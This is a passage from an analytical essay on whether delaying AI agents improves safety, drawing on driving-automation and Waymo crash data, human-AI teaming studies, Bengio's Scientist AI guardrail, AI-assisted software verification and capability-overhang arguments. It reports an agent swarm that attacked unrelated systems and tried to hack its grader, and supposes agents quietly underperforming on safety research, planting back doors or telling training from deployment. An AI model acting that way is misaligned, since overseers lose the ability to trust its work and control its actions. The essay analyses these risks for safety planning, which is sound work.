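| Rear-end | −26% (−45% to 0%) | −43% (−59% to −20%) |
| Lane departure | −25% (−44% to 0%) | −31% (−49% to −7%) |

Cars with partial automation had an advantage on highways, but they had an even larger one on slow roads, where drivers rarely use the system. Below 37 mph, Nissan's lane centering works only when the car is following another vehicle. Something other than the automation must therefore explain at least part of the difference. Headlights may be one factor, because the gap in lane-departure crashes was widest in the dark and Rogues with ProPILOT were more likely to have good headlights. People who pay extra for the system may also drive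 differently. For BMWs, partial automation made no significant difference to lane-departure crashes on highways (−11%, with an interval from −32% to +17%).

IIHS president David Harkey compared partial automation to "power windows or heated seats", a convenience rather than a safety feature. The comparison seems fair for these cars, but they are early models and newer systems may do better.

The evidence is also too weak to rule out harm. Cicchino did not know when drivers had the system switched on, and drivers in a trial of Volvo's version used it for only 8% to 20% of their highway miles on average. If BMW owners used theirs for 15% of their highway miles, and it doubled their rate of lane-departure crashes while it was on, their overall highway rate of these crashes would rise by only about 15%, which is within her interval. Other studies she cites found that drivers using partial automation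 look away from the road more often and for longer.

Crash avoidance features have a much better record than partial automation. Collision warning and emergency braking roughly halved the Rogue's rear-end crash rate on highways, in line with estimates across many manufacturers. HLDI also found that such features reduce claims on Mazdas from 2015 to 2023, and that the benefit grows as Mazda bundles and updates them (Claims Journal, *HLDI*, 2026). On the road, at least, having a machine check the driver seems to work better than having the driver check the machine. Emergency braking still works when the driver's attention slips, which is when partial automation becomes dangerous.

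Carmakers can apply the same lesson to partial automation by having the car monitor its driver. Under the standard in IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, the car should start two kinds of alert within 10 seconds of the driver looking away, and add a third kind or begin an emergency slowdown before 20 seconds have passed. In one test, Lexus's system gave its first alerts after four seconds and began slowing the car after 16.

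### Waymo's record

The most independent evidence on full automation is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), which used crash reports from 2021 to 2024 to compare Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The comparison was difficult mainly because companies had to report even trivial scrapes, whereas people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and kept only those a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

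The study counted 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives Waymo's rate as 1.28 per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. The human rate is based on about 222 billion miles. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The study may slightly understate Waymo's advantage, because many people don't report crashes that a reasonable person would report.

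Waymo publishes its own comparison, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million driverless miles in five urban areas. The rates below are crashes per million miles.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

Waymo adjusts human crash rates to match the parts of each city where its cars drive. The method builds on peer-reviewed work such as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). Waymo has an interest in the result, but its crash counts come from mandatory reports, and anyone can download the data.

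The figures exclude freeway driving, and Waymo has not driven enough miles to compare deaths separately. The news report *Data* describes the one fatal crash in federal records of Waymo collisions between June 2025 and May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle, fell into the road and was hit by another car. Waymo's cars can request information from remote staff in unusual situations, so the service still has some human help.

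Other companies' driverless cars may be less safe than Waymo's. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes involving vehicles from Cruise, another robotaxi company. But only Waymo voluntarily reports its mileage, so nobody can calculate a comparable crash rate for Cruise.

### Why the two records don't line up

Waymo's cars crash 68% less than human drivers, while partial automation has no proven benefit. The two studies behind these findings measured different things, so they don't establish that more autonomy is safer.

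| | Partial automation (Cicchino) | Waymo (Teoh and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | Same models with crash avoidance only | All human drivers in the same areas |
| Automation in use? | Unknown | Always |
| Crashes counted | Rear-end and lane-departure | Any that a reasonable person would report |
| Vehicles | Private cars, model years 2013–2019 | One company's robotaxis |

The choice of comparison group matters most. Waymo's figures compare its cars with a population that includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, whereas Cicchino compared nearly identical cars. An insurance study that Waymo cites is closer to a fair test of autonomy against assistance. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which typically have better safety features than older ones. The reduction against all cars was 92%,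 so Waymo's advantage was only slightly smaller against newer cars.

An ideal study would compare the same Waymo cars with and without a supervising driver. Of the 89 police-reportable Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 25 happened during supervised driving, but the study has mileage only for driverless trips. Even if it had mileage for supervised trips, the comparison would be tricky, because a company will probably use supervisors wherever its cars are least ready to drive alone.

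Waymo's record also comes from a system that was developed for years before its public release. The project began in 2009 and did not offer the public driverless rides until 2020. Google gave up on partial automation as a product, but it did not release an unready driverless car instead. The driving evidence therefore counts against selling the public a machine that works most of the time but needs watching, and much less against delaying autonomy while professionals test it.

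A long delay also causes harm if the autonomous system is already better than people. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation model in which releasing driverless cars that are only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

### People and AI on the same task

In fields other than driving, researchers have compared a person alone, an AI alone and the two together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the teams did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses came in decision-making tasks and in cases where the AI alone was better than the person alone. When the person alone was better than the AI, the team tended to do better than either.

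The team's follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), found the same pattern in a larger set of results. It reports differences in units of standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary.

| Comparison | 2024 review | 2026 update (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Team against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 (+0.45 to +0.61) |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

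If scores follow a bell curve, the 2026 figures mean that an average team would beat about 70% of unaided people, but only about 36% of attempts by the better partner working alone. The gap shows no sign of closing. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, the better partner will more often be the AI, and having a person make the final decision may then lower the average quality of the work.

Results vary widely around the average, though. More than 90% of the variation between results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, so a well-designed team could do much better than the typical one. It is also hard to know in advance whether the person or the AI will do better. And average performance is not the same as safety, because a reviewer who makes an AI slightly less accurate may still be worth having if they prevent a rare disaster.

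### Supervision as a trial period

Human review can also help decide how far an AI should work alone. Suppose a regulator lets an AI prescribe acne creams from a short list. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient. After that, the physician checks only a weekly sample.

Such an arrangement would avoid some of the problems Bainbridge described. The physician judges separate decisions, never has to take over a moving process, and has to approve only a limited number of cases. Each approval or correction also records what the AI would have done alone, so the assistive stage produces evidence about the autonomous one. Partially automated driving produces less such evidence, because the absence of a crash might be due to the car, the driver or luck.

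But 100 patients is a small sample. If an AI makes serious errors at a rate of p, the chance of seeing none in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when p ≈ 3/n, so an AI with a perfect record over 100 patients could still have a serious error rate of about 3%, and one with a perfect record over 500 could have a rate of about 0.6%. The real rate could be higher if the physician missed some errors.

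That would probably be acceptable for acne creams, but more dangerous tasks need far more evidence. Human drivers have 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so by the same rule a driverless car would need to go about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that it was safer. A staged approach also works only if a bad record at one stage would prevent the next.

### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

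Most car crashes are separate events, since one driver's mistake does not cause the same mistake in another city. Society can also usually recover from a single crash, even a fatal one. A crash rate is therefore a good summary of the danger, and a few hundred million miles of driving are enough to answer many questions about safety.

Agents may fail differently from cars because thousands of people can run copies of the same model. Suppose that 10,000 copies are running, and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, about one copy fails each day, and the developer soon learns the failure rate. If instead all the copies share a flaw that the same rare event triggers, no copy fails on almost any day, but all 10,000 fail together when the event occurs. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, but with the shared flaw there is a 96%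 chance that the first year passes without a failure, so a record like Waymo's would be much less reassuring.

Driverless cars can share flaws too. *Data* reports that in May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to fix how its cars handled construction sites. Federal records showed no Waymo incidents related to freeway construction in Phoenix. Waymo could pause the service because it runs the whole fleet. Nobody can recall every copy of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. An agent also can't get back confidential files it has already sent out.

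People also have more reason to attack an AI agent than to confuse a robotaxi, and an attack that works on one copy of an agent will often work on the rest. A system's past performance is a poor guide to how it will cope with someone looking for its weaknesses.

Shared flaws make human supervision of AI agents more valuable in one respect, because one supervisor can catch a flaw that others miss. By contrast, an inattentive driver who misses a hazard may crash however vigilant other drivers are. If 10,000 people each supervise a copy of the same agent, and each has only a 1% chance of noticing a flaw, about 100 of them will notice it. Even careless supervisors could therefore warn the developer, provided that the failure is slow enough to interrupt and the developer can still stop the other copies.

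## Scientist AI: what oversight tools and safety research can be prepared before agents

Even a real delay achieves little unless people use it to make agents safer. In driving, automated checks on human drivers have worked better than human supervision of automated cars, so perhaps machines should check AI agents too. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, wants to build the checker from AI that has no goals of its own. If that is possible, developers could prepare much of the oversight before the most powerful agents arrive.

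### How Scientist AI would work

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called "Scientist AI" because it would try to understand the world without acting on it. Bengio and colleagues think a dangerous agent needs intelligence, a range of possible actions, and goals, meaning that it prefers some outcomes to others. A chess program prefers winning to losing, for example, while a program that estimates the chance of rain has no preference about the weather. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and its range of actions would be limited to answering questions with probabilities.

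One of the system's two parts is a "world model", which takes observations and generates theories about what caused them, with a probability for each theory. A theory is more probable if it fits the observations and less probable if it is complicated. For instance, ten extra bits of description make a theory 1,024 (2^10) times less probable before the observations are considered. Bengio and colleagues expect this penalty to make theories that contain a hidden agenda less probable, because the agenda takes extra bits to describe.

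An "inference machine" then answers questions by averaging over the theories. If D is the data, the probability of an answer Y to a question X is

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D)

where the sum runs over all the theories T. There are far too many theories to add up exactly, so a neural network would approximate the sum.

Suppose an agent is about to delete a folder. The world model assigns a 90% probability to the theory that the folder holds temporary files and 10% to the theory that it holds the only copy of a company's customer records. The probability that deleting it would cause serious harm is 0.1% under the first theory and 80% under the second. The overall risk is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.8, or about 8%. A system that used only the most likely theory would put the risk at 0.1% and allow the deletion.

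Scientist AI would also treat a sentence in a document as evidence that somebody wrote it, and estimate separately whether it is true. Both the sentence's truth and the writer's motives could explain why it was written. An ordinary language model, by contrast, learns to continue what people write, including their lies and flattery. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts Scientist AI's approach with that of current assistants, which developers train to please their users.

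To check an agent, Scientist AI would consider several plausible readings of a safety rule and estimate the probability that the agent's next action breaks at least one of them. It would block the action if that probability were above a threshold. With a threshold of 1%, it would stop the agent from deleting the folder. Unlike a human reviewer, it wouldn't become less attentive after approving a hundred actions.

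Bengio and colleagues write, however, that the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent may find ways around it. A guardrail that developers finish during a delay could therefore be out of date a year after the delay ends. For the plan to work, AI without goals has to remain at least as capable as agents indefinitely, even though developers earn more from agents.

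The old objection that a tool easily becomes an agent applies to Scientist AI too. Someone could ask it what an agent would do to achieve a goal, carry out the answer, report the result and ask again. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and propose guardrails, security measures and laws to prevent it. Their design mainly protects against AI that acquires goals by accident, and does much less about people who want an agent and don't care whether it is safe.

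### What LawZero has built

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop the idea. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, it started with $40 million from donors and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. It had about 40 staff in July 2026. That month, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) reported that LawZero's immediate goal was a guardrail that could be attached to other companies' models, and that it had not decided on its eventual product. LawZero (2026) also announced that month that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the core components at scale.

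The main result so far is a mathematical argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) about how likely training is to accidentally produce a predictor that pursues harmful goals. The central requirement is that training must never reward the predictor for what happens after people see its answers. This rules out even rewarding it when its predictions come true, because it could earn that reward by making the world more predictable. The predictor would learn only from a fixed set of data.

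They also define the guardrail more precisely. It compares the chance of some harm H if the system releases an answer with the chance if it withholds the answer, and withholds it whenever

logit P(H | release) − logit P(H | withhold) ≥ α

where logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)) and α is the chosen threshold. If releasing the answer raises the chance of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the difference is about 2.3. The rule assumes that withholding is the cautious choice. That is usually true of an answer, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records might do more harm than one that finishes. Bengio and colleagues note that agents would need a safe default action for such cases.

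Their main theorem puts a limit on the danger:

chance that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

To define R, they group untrained predictors by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply such a share. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. For example, to harm 100 users of a mental-health chatbot, a guardrail might have to misjudge 100 critical moments in each user's conversations. If one predictor in 100 makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10^−20,000.

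This example assumes that the mistakes are independent, which the theorem does not, and the assumption is doubtful. A predictor that failed to recognise one style of manipulation could make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason, and then the share of dangerous predictors might be closer to one in 100 than to 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate could fail if the harmful mistakes barely affect the training score. They also say that nobody can directly calculate C or R in practice. Researchers could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

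The argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, mistakes caused by too little data, or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. A guardrail could also approve many actions that are individually harmless but harmful together, so the whole sequence needs its own check. There is no finished algorithm for distinguishing "somebody wrote this" from "this is true", only a list of requirements.

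LawZero has published some experiments, but they used existing models. In one described on its research page, open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity, and often located the disturbance perfectly. Because developers use one such disturbance in training, a model might learn to distinguish training from real use and behave differently in each. That is a concern for testing guardrails, but the experiment reveals little about whether Scientist AI would work.

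Nearly a year and a half after its founding, LawZero had a theory and a plan but no public guardrail that others could test. This partly supports delay, because agents that can finish a week's work have arrived before the tool meant to check them. It also suggests how long a useful delay would have to be, since a benchmark reform that gained 81 days would do little for a project that expects to take about two years to reach its first products. In case the tool was needed early, Bengio and colleagues had planned a quick version adapted from an existing language model alongside the slower one trained from scratch.

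LawZero is also researching agentic extensions, according to its announcement of the safety case, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). Bengio now wants more than a change in the order of development, and is urging companies, governments and laboratory employees to stop developing ever more capable systems, according to CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers*.

### Aguirre's three properties

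In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) also proposes building tools before agents, but he distinguishes the two differently. He describes artificial general intelligence as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and wants to prevent systems from having all three. His category of "Tool AI" could include a driverless taxi, which is autonomous and skilled but can only drive, and a chatbot, which may have broad knowledge but leaves a person to decide what to do with its answers, provided that people can control each system to a degree that matches its abilities.

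Aguirre leaves open the possibility of building more independent systems later, once people have the scientific understanding and the institutions to do it safely. He sets no date, and the delay could last a very long time because his worries go well beyond accidents. He thinks that even if superhuman AI did exactly what its owners wanted, it would concentrate power, replace most intellectual work and give rival countries a reason to fight, problems that a perfect guardrail would not solve.

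Aguirre's approach has the same weakness as Karnofsky's tools, because autonomy is the easiest of the three properties to add later. Bengio would address this by training the model to have no goals. Aguirre relies more on law. He wants governments to cap the computing power that companies use to train and run AI, make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties, and legally protect those who build more limited ones.

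The liability rule seems the more promising way to influence the order in which products arrive, because it would affect profits directly, whereas a new benchmark mostly affects reputation. An insurer would presumably charge a company lower annual premiums for selling an adviser than for selling an agent.

### Defences that AI has already strengthened

Aguirre expects AI tools to help people manage more powerful AI. Software security is a good place to look for evidence, since secure software protects against both criminals who use agents and agents that break out of their restrictions.

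In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a software verification company, announced that they had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Programmers usually look for crashes by "fuzzing", or feeding a program huge numbers of varied inputs, but they can't try every input. The Ukrainian outlet РБК-Украина reported in *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* that Anthropic's model Claude turned existing fuzzing tests into exact mathematical statements. It then wrote proofs that 239 entry points into the libraries would not cause a crash under stated conditions. When it found a bug, it corrected the code and proved the corrected version. One bug appeared only with an image file of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which helps explain why ordinary tests had missed it for years.

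The guarantees cover only particular properties of single-threaded programs, compiled for one family of chips and running in a simplified model of Linux. Still, proofs of this kind used to take a great deal of work. Anthropic gives the example of the seL4 operating system kernel, which took 20 person-years to verify.

Most of this work was agentic. Claude wrote the statements, proofs and corrections, and nobody had to check the code line by line. Galois' earlier *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes something closer to assistance, in which Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps but an expert had to act as "project manager" throughout. With that much supervision, a project covering 123 libraries would have needed a great deal of expert time. Even agents struggle with large proofs unless their work is organised. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, groups of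 Claude agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively, but they succeeded after moving to a platform that kept a map of the statements they still had to prove.

Writing proofs is an unusually safe job for an agent. In the Theorem project, a separate program called Rocq checked every proof, so nobody had to trust Claude's reasoning. An agent could still prove the wrong thing. Metz explains in *Cyber Defence* that someone must first specify how an application should behave, and designers can't anticipate everything that will happen once people use it. A person with limited time should probably spend it checking the specification rather than the proof.

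Another Anthropic experiment gives a better idea of what a person can contribute. Researchers asked Claude Mythos 5 to rediscover 21 known bugs in which software broke one of its own rules (Help Net Security, *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, 2026).

| Method | Bugs found without being told the rule | Bugs found when told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
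| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |

Two other methods did much worse. Without the rule, neither found any bugs. With it, fuzzing with the model's help found only one confirmed bug, and symbolic execution, which analyses a program's possible paths mathematically, found only two. Knowing the rule mattered far more than the choice between the two better methods. The model could submit up to 1,000 test inputs per run with every method, so the experiment didn't compare an agent with a model that only gives advice. But it suggests that a programmer who knows what the software is supposed to do can replace much of the agent's independent exploration.

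The model's ability was harder to replace. With agentic review and no help, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of the newer models recalled older bugs from their training data, but the order was the same for the nine bugs that no model recalled, where the three models found none, one and five respectively. A developer that held back training to limit autonomy might have given up much of this improvement.

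Finding bugs is only the first step, and checking and fixing them takes time. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected companies and open-source groups access to Claude Mythos Preview, which can find unknown flaws and write programs to exploit them on its own. It withheld the model from the public so that defenders could use it first. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that by late May the participants had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. In open-source projects alone, the model had flagged 6,202, of which Anthropic and outside security firms had assessed 1,752, or 28%. More than 90% of those assessed were real. The volunteers and small teams who maintain the software could not fix flaws as quickly as the model found them.

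This is the most direct evidence that extra months can be useful, because each month lets maintainers repair more software before attackers have similar models. But Anthropic delayed the release of an agent it had already trained, and the defenders needed that agent. Agents may also speed up the repairs. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions an OpenAI project in which AI found, confirmed and drafted patches for nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel.

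### What nobody could study in 2023

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for slowing AI progress now, but thinks the 2023 proposals to pause AI made little sense because nobody could answer the question "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Today's models can teach researchers a great deal, and he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk.

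His main example is a 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and the swarm tried to hack the program grading it. It is hard to see how anyone could have discovered this behavior by studying a chatbot that answers one person at a time.

Amodei has a stake in this argument, since his company spent those three years building frontier models, and he is right about only part of the work. The mathematics of Scientist AI, the basic methods of software verification and the drafting of liability laws did not depend on the agents of 2026. Patriquin reports that Bengio, the lead signatory of a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, began the work that became LawZero in spring 2024.

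| Work | What people can do without agents | What they need agents for |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Develop the theory, train the predictor, test its probabilities on past events | Finding out whether an agent can get around it |
| Secure software | Specify how programs should behave, review and install patches | Searching and proving at large scale |
| Agent behaviour | Predict possible failures | Observing collusion, deception and recklessness in long tasks |
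| Law and institutions | Write liability rules and reporting requirements | Evidence about which failures are common |

Researchers can study agents that haven't been released. A developer that trains an agent and keeps it in a secure laboratory can do all the work in the last column, at least on a small scale, but almost none of that work is possible without training an agent. Delaying release is therefore much better for preparation than delaying training, although it leaves the developer's own staff and computers exposed to the agent.

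### Agents that do the safety research

Agents are also starting to do safety research, so delaying them postpones their help as well as their risks. How much this slows safety research depends on how useful they are. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes an experiment in which Peter Kirgis of Princeton University and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers on AI, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The original researchers gave the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Two papers are a small sample, but they suggest that agents are better at running experiments than at deciding what the results mean.

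Agents could also be less useful for safety research than for other research. Suppose an agent completes 16% of a set of coding tasks when researchers present them as work to make AI more capable, but only 10% of matching tasks when they present them as safety research. The agent might hold back because some safety research looks bad out of context, such as teaching a model to evade monitors so that researchers can improve the monitors.

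If an agent openly refused to help with safety research, the harm would be limited, since the researchers could find another way to do the work. If it quietly did the work badly, they might abandon a good idea or trust a bad result. Bengio and colleagues worry about the worse possibility that an untrusted agent might deliberately mislead researchers, for example by proposing code with a hidden back door.

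A simple calculation shows when the lost labour would outweigh a delay. Suppose that people with AI assistants produce one unit of safety research a year, and that useful agents raise this to m units. The important period for agents' labour is the interval between the first useful agents and the first dangerous ones. If a delay of D years pushes back both ends of that interval equally, no labour is lost, because the agents do the same research later and people gain D extra years beforehand. If the delay also shortens the interval by s years, the net gain is

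D − ms

With m = 3, a one-year delay helps only if the interval shrinks by less than four months. Adding a year to the interval itself, once useful agents exist, would be worth three units instead of one. This puts Amodei's point in numbers, and Christiano also valued time later in AI's development more than time in 2023.

The right value of m might be lower for safety research than for other research. If agents lost the same share of their usefulness on safety work as the imagined agent that completed 10% of its tasks instead of 16%, m would fall from 3 to about 1.9. The one-year delay would then still help if the interval shrank by up to six months, and the lost labour would be a weaker objection to delay. But the same agents would still speed up the research that makes AI more capable, which would itself shorten the interval. Safety research that an agent did badly without anyone noticing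 could also be worse than none, if a company relied on it to decide that its next agent was safe to release.

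## The first language-model agents of 2023: whether delay stores up a faster jump

Delaying agents can backfire if it shortens the time between the first useful agents and the first dangerous ones. Critics expect a capability overhang to have this effect, because models keep improving while agent development is delayed. GPT-4 is a useful test case because OpenAI released it before anyone had put much work into making language models act as agents. Researchers later measured how much its performance as an agent improved without changes to the model.

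### An agent in sixteen days

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. On 30 March Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, published AutoGPT, a free scaffold that turned the model into an agent. The user typed a role, an objective and up to five sub-goals. AutoGPT had GPT-4 split the objective into smaller tasks and choose an action, such as searching the web or saving a file. It carried out the action, added the result to the next prompt, and repeated the cycle without new instructions.

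AutoGPT soon topped the list of trending projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. One user told a version called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity, and it looked up nuclear weapons and posted rude tweets about people. AutoGPT often forgot what it had already done and got stuck repeating the same task. Each step needed a paid call to GPT-4, so these loops could get expensive.

Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, tested it on questions that are simple for people but take several steps, such as finding a clinical trial's enrolment figure on a government website. People answered 92% correctly. The researchers called AutoGPT's results disappointing and noted that it was slow. *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) lists scores for several systems built on GPT-4:

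| System | GAIA score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 4% |
| AutoGPT | 5% |
| GPT-4 with plugins that a person picked for each question | 15% |
| FRIDAY, a later scaffold | 24% |

In late 2023, GPT-4 did far better when a person chose its tools than when AutoGPT chose them. Mialon and colleagues thought this collaboration gave the best score for the time it took. By April 2024, though, a better scaffold had overtaken that combination. Some of the improvement came from web access, which many of the questions require, and OpenAI also updated GPT-4 during the year. Even so, GPT-4 could clearly do more as an agent than it had done with AutoGPT.

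### Christiano's argument

In summer 2023 Paul Christiano argued that neglecting agents might be dangerous, as part of his case for publishing evaluations of them. Companies were investing billions of dollars in larger language models. If they invested only millions in agents, and agents mattered a lot for what AI could do, a small extra investment could later cause a large jump in capabilities. He compared the neglected improvements to "dry tinder".

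Christiano guessed that if better agents sped up AI progress by one day in 2023, this would slow later progress by about half a day, because the early work would use up the easy improvements. He was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days.

He also thought that extra time would be more valuable later. Once AI is powerful, many more people will work on its risks, and they can study failures in systems similar to the ones they fear. He guessed that an extra day at that stage would be worth about two days in 2023, and in many cases much more. For policy, he expected the value of a day to double several more times, because governments respond to what AI can already do.

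On these figures, speeding up agents by a day loses one day in 2023 and gains half a day later that is worth twice as much, so the gain and loss cancel. Christiano was unsure whether faster progress on agents would be good or bad overall, but he tentatively guessed that it would be good, partly because he thought such agents were safer than larger models. He still strongly discouraged people from building better agents as a way to improve safety, since companies would find the same improvements anyway.

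To show how early progress might help, he imagined that people had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, with more researchers and worse computers. He thought the world would then be safer, because further progress would have been very expensive and easier to regulate.

### What a day of delay is worth

Christiano was writing about acceleration. Applying his figures to delay is an extension of his argument, not a calculation he made himself.

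A one-day delay gives people an extra day now. If progress then runs faster, they lose c days later, where c is the clawback, the share of the delay that disappears. If each later day is worth v times as much as a day now, the net value of the delay, in present days, is

1 − cv

| Clawback (c) | Value of a later day (v) | Net value of one day's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2 | +0.8 |
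| 0.5 | 4 | −1 |

In the last row, the delay postpones dangerous AI but still does harm. Suppose it lasts 100 days and dangerous AI arrives 50 days later than it otherwise would. People gain 100 days with weak AI but lose 50 days with strong AI, which are worth 200 days with weak AI.

The delay helps whenever c is below 1/v. With v = 2, Christiano's range for c gives results from +1 to −0.8, so delay could help or hurt on his figures. The formula has the same form as D − ms, used earlier for agents' research labour, but v also covers policy and everything else that makes later time more useful.

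If agents improve faster after a delay, this is unlikely to undo the same share of the delay's benefit for every danger. Suppose agents don't improve for a year while models do, and then agents improve at twice their usual pace until they reach the level they would have had without the delay.

| Danger originally due in | Danger now arrives in | Clawback | Net value per day of delay, if v = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
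| 100 days | 415 days | 0.14 | +0.73 |
| 365 days | 548 days | 0.5 | 0 |
| 730 days | 730 days | 1 | −1 |

In this example, the delay is worthwhile only against dangers less than a year away. A danger two years away still arrives in two years, but people have one year instead of two to learn from advancing agents. If agents caught up at three times their usual pace, the cut-off would fall from a year to about nine months.

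The value of later time changes too. When dangerous AI is already close, hardly any later day is worth more than today, so v approaches 1 and the delay helps for any clawback below 1. It is therefore consistent to have doubts about a delay in 2023 and want a pause in 2026, as Christiano does.

His argument also implies that holding back agents alone would cause some clawback, because models and chips would keep improving. He pointed out that speeding up every kind of progress by a day brings everything forward by exactly one day, so the average clawback across all kinds is zero. By the same logic, pausing models, chips and agents together would cause none.

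### Habryka's objection

Christiano's other reason for tolerating faster work on agents was that he thought scaffolds like AutoGPT were unusually safe. They break a goal into steps that people can read, and the model chooses each step by predicting what a person would approve of. He thought these scaffolds might become as useful as people before anyone saw serious reward hacking, where an AI earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted.

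Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, replied that agents would probably not develop this way. AutoGPT did not really work, and he knew of almost no task where splitting the work across separate model calls did better than a good prompt. He expected companies to use end-to-end reinforcement learning in complicated environments, which lets a model find its own methods. He thought this was among the worst ways for AI to develop because the resulting agents would be hard to audit or align.

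Another commenter pointed Habryka to Voyager, a scaffold that played Minecraft fairly well and did worse when its designers removed parts of it. Habryka agreed it was a good example, but guessed that if OpenAI wanted to solve such a problem, it would mostly use reinforcement learning, with a simpler scaffold that mattered little.

The disagreement affects what a delay would have to target. If scaffolds can bring out most of a model's unused ability, anyone with access to the model can do this by writing some software, and a developer that refuses to build agents achieves little. If agents depend mainly on training, the developer has much more control, because outsiders can't train a model whose parameters they don't have.

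### How much scaffolds add

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compared many improvements of this kind by converting them into training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. An improvement's "compute-equivalent gain" is how many times as much training compute a model without the improvement would need to perform as well. For instance, a small model that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20.

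Most of the techniques studied had a gain above 5. An agent scaffold called LATS had a gain above 10 on short programming problems, though it made the model about 80 times as expensive to run. If developers were increasing training compute fourfold each year, a tenfold gain would equal about 20 months of that growth.

Davidson and colleagues based these figures on other researchers' results and had little confidence in any single estimate. They also didn't know how much several techniques would help when combined, or whether the gains would hold for larger models. Each gain applies only to particular tests, whereas a larger model usually improves at almost everything.

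A more direct test comes from Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-agent*, who kept GPT-4 Turbo unchanged and varied only the software around it. They used SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model has to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. On a smaller set of 300 problems, they compared three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Problems solved | Average cost per solved problem |
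|---|---|---|
| The model gets relevant files and writes one answer | 2.7% | $0.13 |
| The model works in a loop with an ordinary command line | 11% | $1.46 |
| The model works in a loop with SWE-agent's tools | 18% | $1.67 |

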